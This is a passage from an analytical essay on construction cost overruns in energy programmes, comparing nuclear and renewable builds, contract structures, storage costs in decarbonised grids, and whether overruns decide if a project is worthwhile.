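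Finishing the design before construction serves a similar purpose and is also meant to avoid rework. Preparation before the final investment decision costs 5% to 10% of the total for wind and solar farms, according to Greig and colleagues, so a developer who abandons a 1 billion wind farm at that point loses 50 to 100 million. Delay is also much cheaper before construction than during it. At 6% interest, a year's wait costs 30 million if the owner has spent 500 million, and 300 million if it has spent 5 billion. Greig and colleagues admit that "go slow to go fast" will seem to many people incompatible with the urgency of climate change. Waiting does mean burning fossil fuels for longer, but so does rushing a project that then finishes late.

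Repeating a design should lower the average cost per reactor but may make the programme's total cost more uncertain. Power Magazine reports a forecast from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that the next two AP1000 reactors could cost $8,300 to $10,375 per kilowatt, compared with about $15,000 at Vogtle. Part of that gap is probably interest, which the Vogtle figure includes, and the rest is a predicted saving. Suppose the costs of ten reactors each have a standard deviation of 60 points, and using one design raises the correlation between them from 0.2 to 0.6. The programme's standard deviation rises from 32 points to 48, which adds about 14 points to the contingency needed for P80. Repetition would have to lower the expected cost by more than that to reduce the P80 budget.

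Smaller units spread the risk if they are at least as predictable as large ones. With a correlation of 0.3 between projects, replacing one large project with ten small ones lowers the standard deviation from 60 points to about 36. However, small wind farms, solar farms and power lines overran more than large ones in the 2014 data that Grist describes. A better argument for small units is that the owner can build one and see what it costs before deciding whether to order more.

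Auctions and fixed-price contracts move the risk to developers, who charge for taking it. *Ex Ante Construction Costs in the European Road Sector* (Blanc-Brude, Goldsmith and Valila, 2007) compared roads built under public-private partnerships, in which a company usually bears the construction risk, with conventionally procured roads. The partnership roads cost 24% more at the contract stage, about the same as the usual overrun on a conventional road. Governments therefore seem to have paid for a more certain price, without saving much on construction. That may still suit a treasury that cannot easily find extra money later. But Commonwealth Wind's cancelled contracts and Westinghouse's bankruptcy show that a developer may not deliver at the agreed price.

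### Whether modular technologies only move the cost elsewhere

Sovacool told Hurley that wind and solar have "financial advantages related to less construction risk". Sceptics reply that a wind farm can meet its budget while someone else pays for the storage, power lines and backup plants it needs. In the example, the nuclear programme should cost about 40 billion more than the renewable one after overruns. If both produced the same amount of electricity, the renewable programme could spend up to that much on extra grid and storage capacity before losing its cost advantage. Whether that would be enough depends on the country and on how reliable and clean the system has to be.

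*Modelling reliability under deep decarbonisation of the European electricity grid* (2025) varies the price of storage in a system that meets 99.97% of demand.

| Share of electricity from gas | Storage price per kWh | Annual system cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $400 | $515 billion |
| 1% | $400 | $347 billion |
| 1% | $10 | $311 billion |
| 2% | $400 | $318 billion |

When storage is expensive, eliminating the last 1% of gas costs $168 billion a year, about a third of the total cost. If the system keeps that 1%, making storage 40 times cheaper saves only another $36 billion. Reliability can be very expensive, as sceptics argue, but most of the extra cost comes from the last small share of supply. A government could keep some gas plants for rare shortages and pay to remove the remaining emissions elsewhere, if that costs less.

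Reactors can also supply electricity during those shortages. When Duan and Caldeira used 2019 costs and excluded power from biomass, nuclear dominated their model's cleanest American systems. Excluding nuclear as well raised the system's cost substantially. With projected 2050 costs, the model rarely used nuclear, because wind and solar had become much cheaper. They used only one 2050 cost projection for nuclear, so they did not test how a cheaper reactor would compete.

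*Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems* (2026) varies nuclear costs. In its model of Britain, nuclear's steady output justifies a relatively high price, but apparently not the current cost of building reactors. For the Nordic countries, *Planning for climate neutrality in the Nordic power sector* (2026) cites earlier work in which total costs were similar across different nuclear shares when renewables were more expensive and wind output was lower. That result may not apply to countries without the large hydropower reserves that Norway and Sweden have to balance their grids.

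System models can also mishandle overruns. Greig and colleagues note that these models typically assume that developers build everything flawlessly. If a modeller enters budgets for new reactors without an uplift, the model's plan will probably include too many reactors. If the modeller enters the final cost of Vogtle or Flamanville, adding a 102.5% uplift would count the overrun twice.

A renewable system's cost can be uncertain even when projects have a good construction record. In *A multi-model framework for identifying affordable low-carbon electricity pathways for India* (2026), high wind, solar and storage prices raise the system's cost in 2050 by 18%, while low prices cut it by 22%. Both changes are much larger than the renewable programme's expected overrun of 1%. A government that plans to buy most of its equipment in the 2030s or 2040s should therefore worry more about future prices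 than about overruns after it signs the contracts.

A sensible strategy is to build wind, solar and power lines now where they are already competitive, and to delay large commitments on the last few per cent of supply. Duan and Caldeira reach a similar conclusion. They took the cheapest system for each of 243 combinations of costs, then recalculated its cost under all the others. Systems with a low average cost also tended to vary less in cost, while those that relied on a breakthrough in geothermal power could become expensive without one. However, a government that wants a reactor in 2045 may have to start preparing it in the early 2030s.

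### Why an overrun does not settle whether a programme is worthwhile

A project can go far over budget and still be worth its cost if its benefits are large enough. Bartlett and colleagues report that dams on average cost 75% more than estimated and deliver 11% less benefit. With these average errors, a dam forecast to return twice its cost would barely break even, returning 1.02 times its actual cost (2 × 0.89 / 1.75), while one forecast to return three times its cost would still return about 1.5 times. Bartlett and colleagues give no benefit figure for solar power, so the same calculation is not possible there.

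Norwegian researchers judge a project's value separately from its budget. According to Klakegg, they score projects about five years after opening on six criteria, including whether the project met a real need and whether its benefits exceeded its costs. Keeping to budget counts towards only one of them.

Forecasts of the spending a programme will avoid can also be wrong. Suppose the nuclear and renewable programmes are each forecast to avoid gas spending with a present value of 130 billion, not counting any climate benefit. The nuclear programme costs 142 billion after its expected overrun, so it loses 12 billion. If gas is 30% more expensive than forecast, the nuclear programme avoids 169 billion and gains 27 billion. If gas is 30% cheaper than forecast, the renewable programme avoids only 91 billion and loses about 10 billion, even though it finishes within about 1% of its budget.
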